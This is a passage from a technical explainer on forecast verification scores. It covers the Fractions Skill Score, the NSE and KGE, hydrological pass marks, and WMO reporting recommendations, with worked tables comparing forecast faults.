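On a basic Taylor diagram, the misordered, averaged and damped forecasts, which all have an NSE of 0.60, lie at different places on a circle around the perfect point, so a reader can see that their faults differ. The too-wet forecast, which has the same NSE, lies exactly on the perfect point because the diagram leaves out bias. Anyone using the diagram for river flow therefore needs to report the volume error separately.

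### Testing a score by changing one error at a time

If a shower is forecast 10 km from where it fell, squared error counts two errors, one at the forecast location and one where the rain fell. It does the same for a flood peak forecast on the wrong day. Forecasters call this the double penalty. One response is to compare neighbourhoods instead of single points. The Fractions Skill Score (FSS) is calculated by classifying each grid cell as wet or dry, then comparing the forecast and observed fractions of wet cells around every location.

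Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, wrote the score in terms of means, standard deviations and correlation. He then changed one of them at a time to see where the score was highest. With C for the observed standard deviation divided by the observed mean, and with all the statistics referring to the neighbourhood fractions,

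FSS = 2(β + αrC²) / (1 + β² + C²(1 + α²))

The Brier Divergence Skill Score compares the same fractions but has the form of the NSE, with a baseline that does not depend on the forecast. For C = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the formulas give these scores. (The baseline for the Brier Divergence Skill Score has the right mean and spread but no correlation with the observations.)

| Forecast | β | α | FSS | Brier Divergence Skill Score |
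|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right mean and spread | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 30% too much rain | 1.3 | 1 | 0.768 | 0.455 |
| Damped by half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.625 |

The FSS is biased towards forecasts that cover too large an area with rain, because its baseline is calculated partly from the forecast itself. Predicting more rain therefore makes the baseline worse as well. Antonio recommends defining "wet" by a percentile, such as the wettest 5% of cells in each map, which gives the forecast and observed maps the same number of wet cells and removes the bias.

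Damping can raise both scores, but it raises the FSS much less. In the table, halving the spread raises the FSS by 0.019 and the Brier Divergence Skill Score by 0.125. The FSS's advantage depends on C, which shrinks as the neighbourhoods get larger. For very large neighbourhoods and an unbiased forecast, the FSS also peaks at α = r.

Antonio points out that real errors do not vary independently. A model that produces less rain will usually have a different spread and correlation too, and some combinations of these values in the formula could not occur on any map. The method therefore shows which forecasts would score well, but not whether a forecaster or an automatic search could produce them.

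Antonio's test suits forecasts that need realistic showers rather than best estimates. It requires that a score never improve when one statistic moves away from its observed value, which is true of the KGE but not the NSE. By that standard, the rain forecaster with honest probabilities of 20% and 80% should have said 0% and 100%. Antonio does not recommend switching to the KGE, noting that it may be harder to interpret and that weather forecasters have hardly explored it.

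### Pass marks and paired scores in hydrology

Hydrologists often grade models by fixed bands of NSE, with 0.5 as a common pass mark for monthly flows. Weather forecasters also use a fixed threshold, an anomaly correlation of 60%. ECMWF ties that threshold to a stated use, predicting large-scale weather patterns, whereas hydrologists apply a general NSE pass mark to very different rivers and purposes.

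An NSE of 0.5 guarantees little. An unbiased simulation with the same spread as the observations needs a correlation of 0.75 to reach it, but one damped to α = r needs only 0.71. Persistence reaches 0.5 wherever consecutive values have a correlation of at least 0.75, and the calendar-day average also reaches it on a strongly seasonal river. A model rated "satisfactory" at this threshold can therefore perform worse than a method that needs no model.

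Many recent studies report the KGE beside the NSE. *RiverFormer* (2026) gives both for five forecasting systems at 1,033 gauges, and the two scores sometimes rank the systems differently. At the 102 African gauges, a machine-learned system called RiverMamba had a median KGE of 0.28, compared with 0.16 for GloFAS, a physics-based system. But GloFAS had the higher median NSE, at −0.11 compared with −0.56 for RiverMamba.

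The disagreement is a useful warning, but it does not identify the fault. Two scores cannot determine three unknown components, and these two invented simulations have almost the same pair of scores as RiverMamba's medians:

| Fault | r | α | β | KGE | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings far too large | 0.645 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| 60% too much water | 0.60 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.28 | −0.56 |

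The second row assumes that the observed standard deviation is 0.69 times the mean flow. A modeller would respond differently to each of these faults. The median KGE and median NSE may also come from different gauges, so readers can't calculate the components from them. Publishing the medians of r, α and β would take three more columns.

The same study shows why a score for the whole record is not enough to judge whether a forecast suits its purpose. It also measured how well each system detected days with floods above various sizes, counting both missed floods and false alarms. GloFAS had the lowest overall median NSE of the five, at 0.16, so a flood agency choosing by NSE alone would have rejected it. But it was the best at detecting floods so large that they occur about once in 20 years. This ranking is uncertain because there were only 92 such flood days.

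WMO has also issued guidelines on verifying hydrological forecasts, according to Smart Water Magazine. Even without new rules, hydrologists could adopt most of what weather forecasters already do. A report on a simulation could include:

- The correlation, the variability ratio and the difference in means, calculated before any correction to the output. WMO made these mandatory at every grid point.
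- The number of pairs, both means, both standard deviations, and the squared errors of the forecast and the baseline. WMO recommended publishing all of these, and from them a reader can calculate Murphy's split, the additive split or the KGE.
- Skill over the most accurate simple baseline that the user could have had, following Murphy, with the baseline named.
- Separate results for each season. WMO told centres not to mix seasons, and *Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can overstate skill, though each group still needs enough data.
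- A range for every score. WMO suggests resampling daily weather forecasts in blocks of three days, because errors on neighbouring days are related. Rivers have longer memories, so resampling whole years, as gumboot does, is safer.
- The exact formula for any score with several versions. Antonio writes the KGE with observed values divided by forecast values, the reverse of the usual ratios, and that version would lower the five-day example from 0.59 to 0.40.
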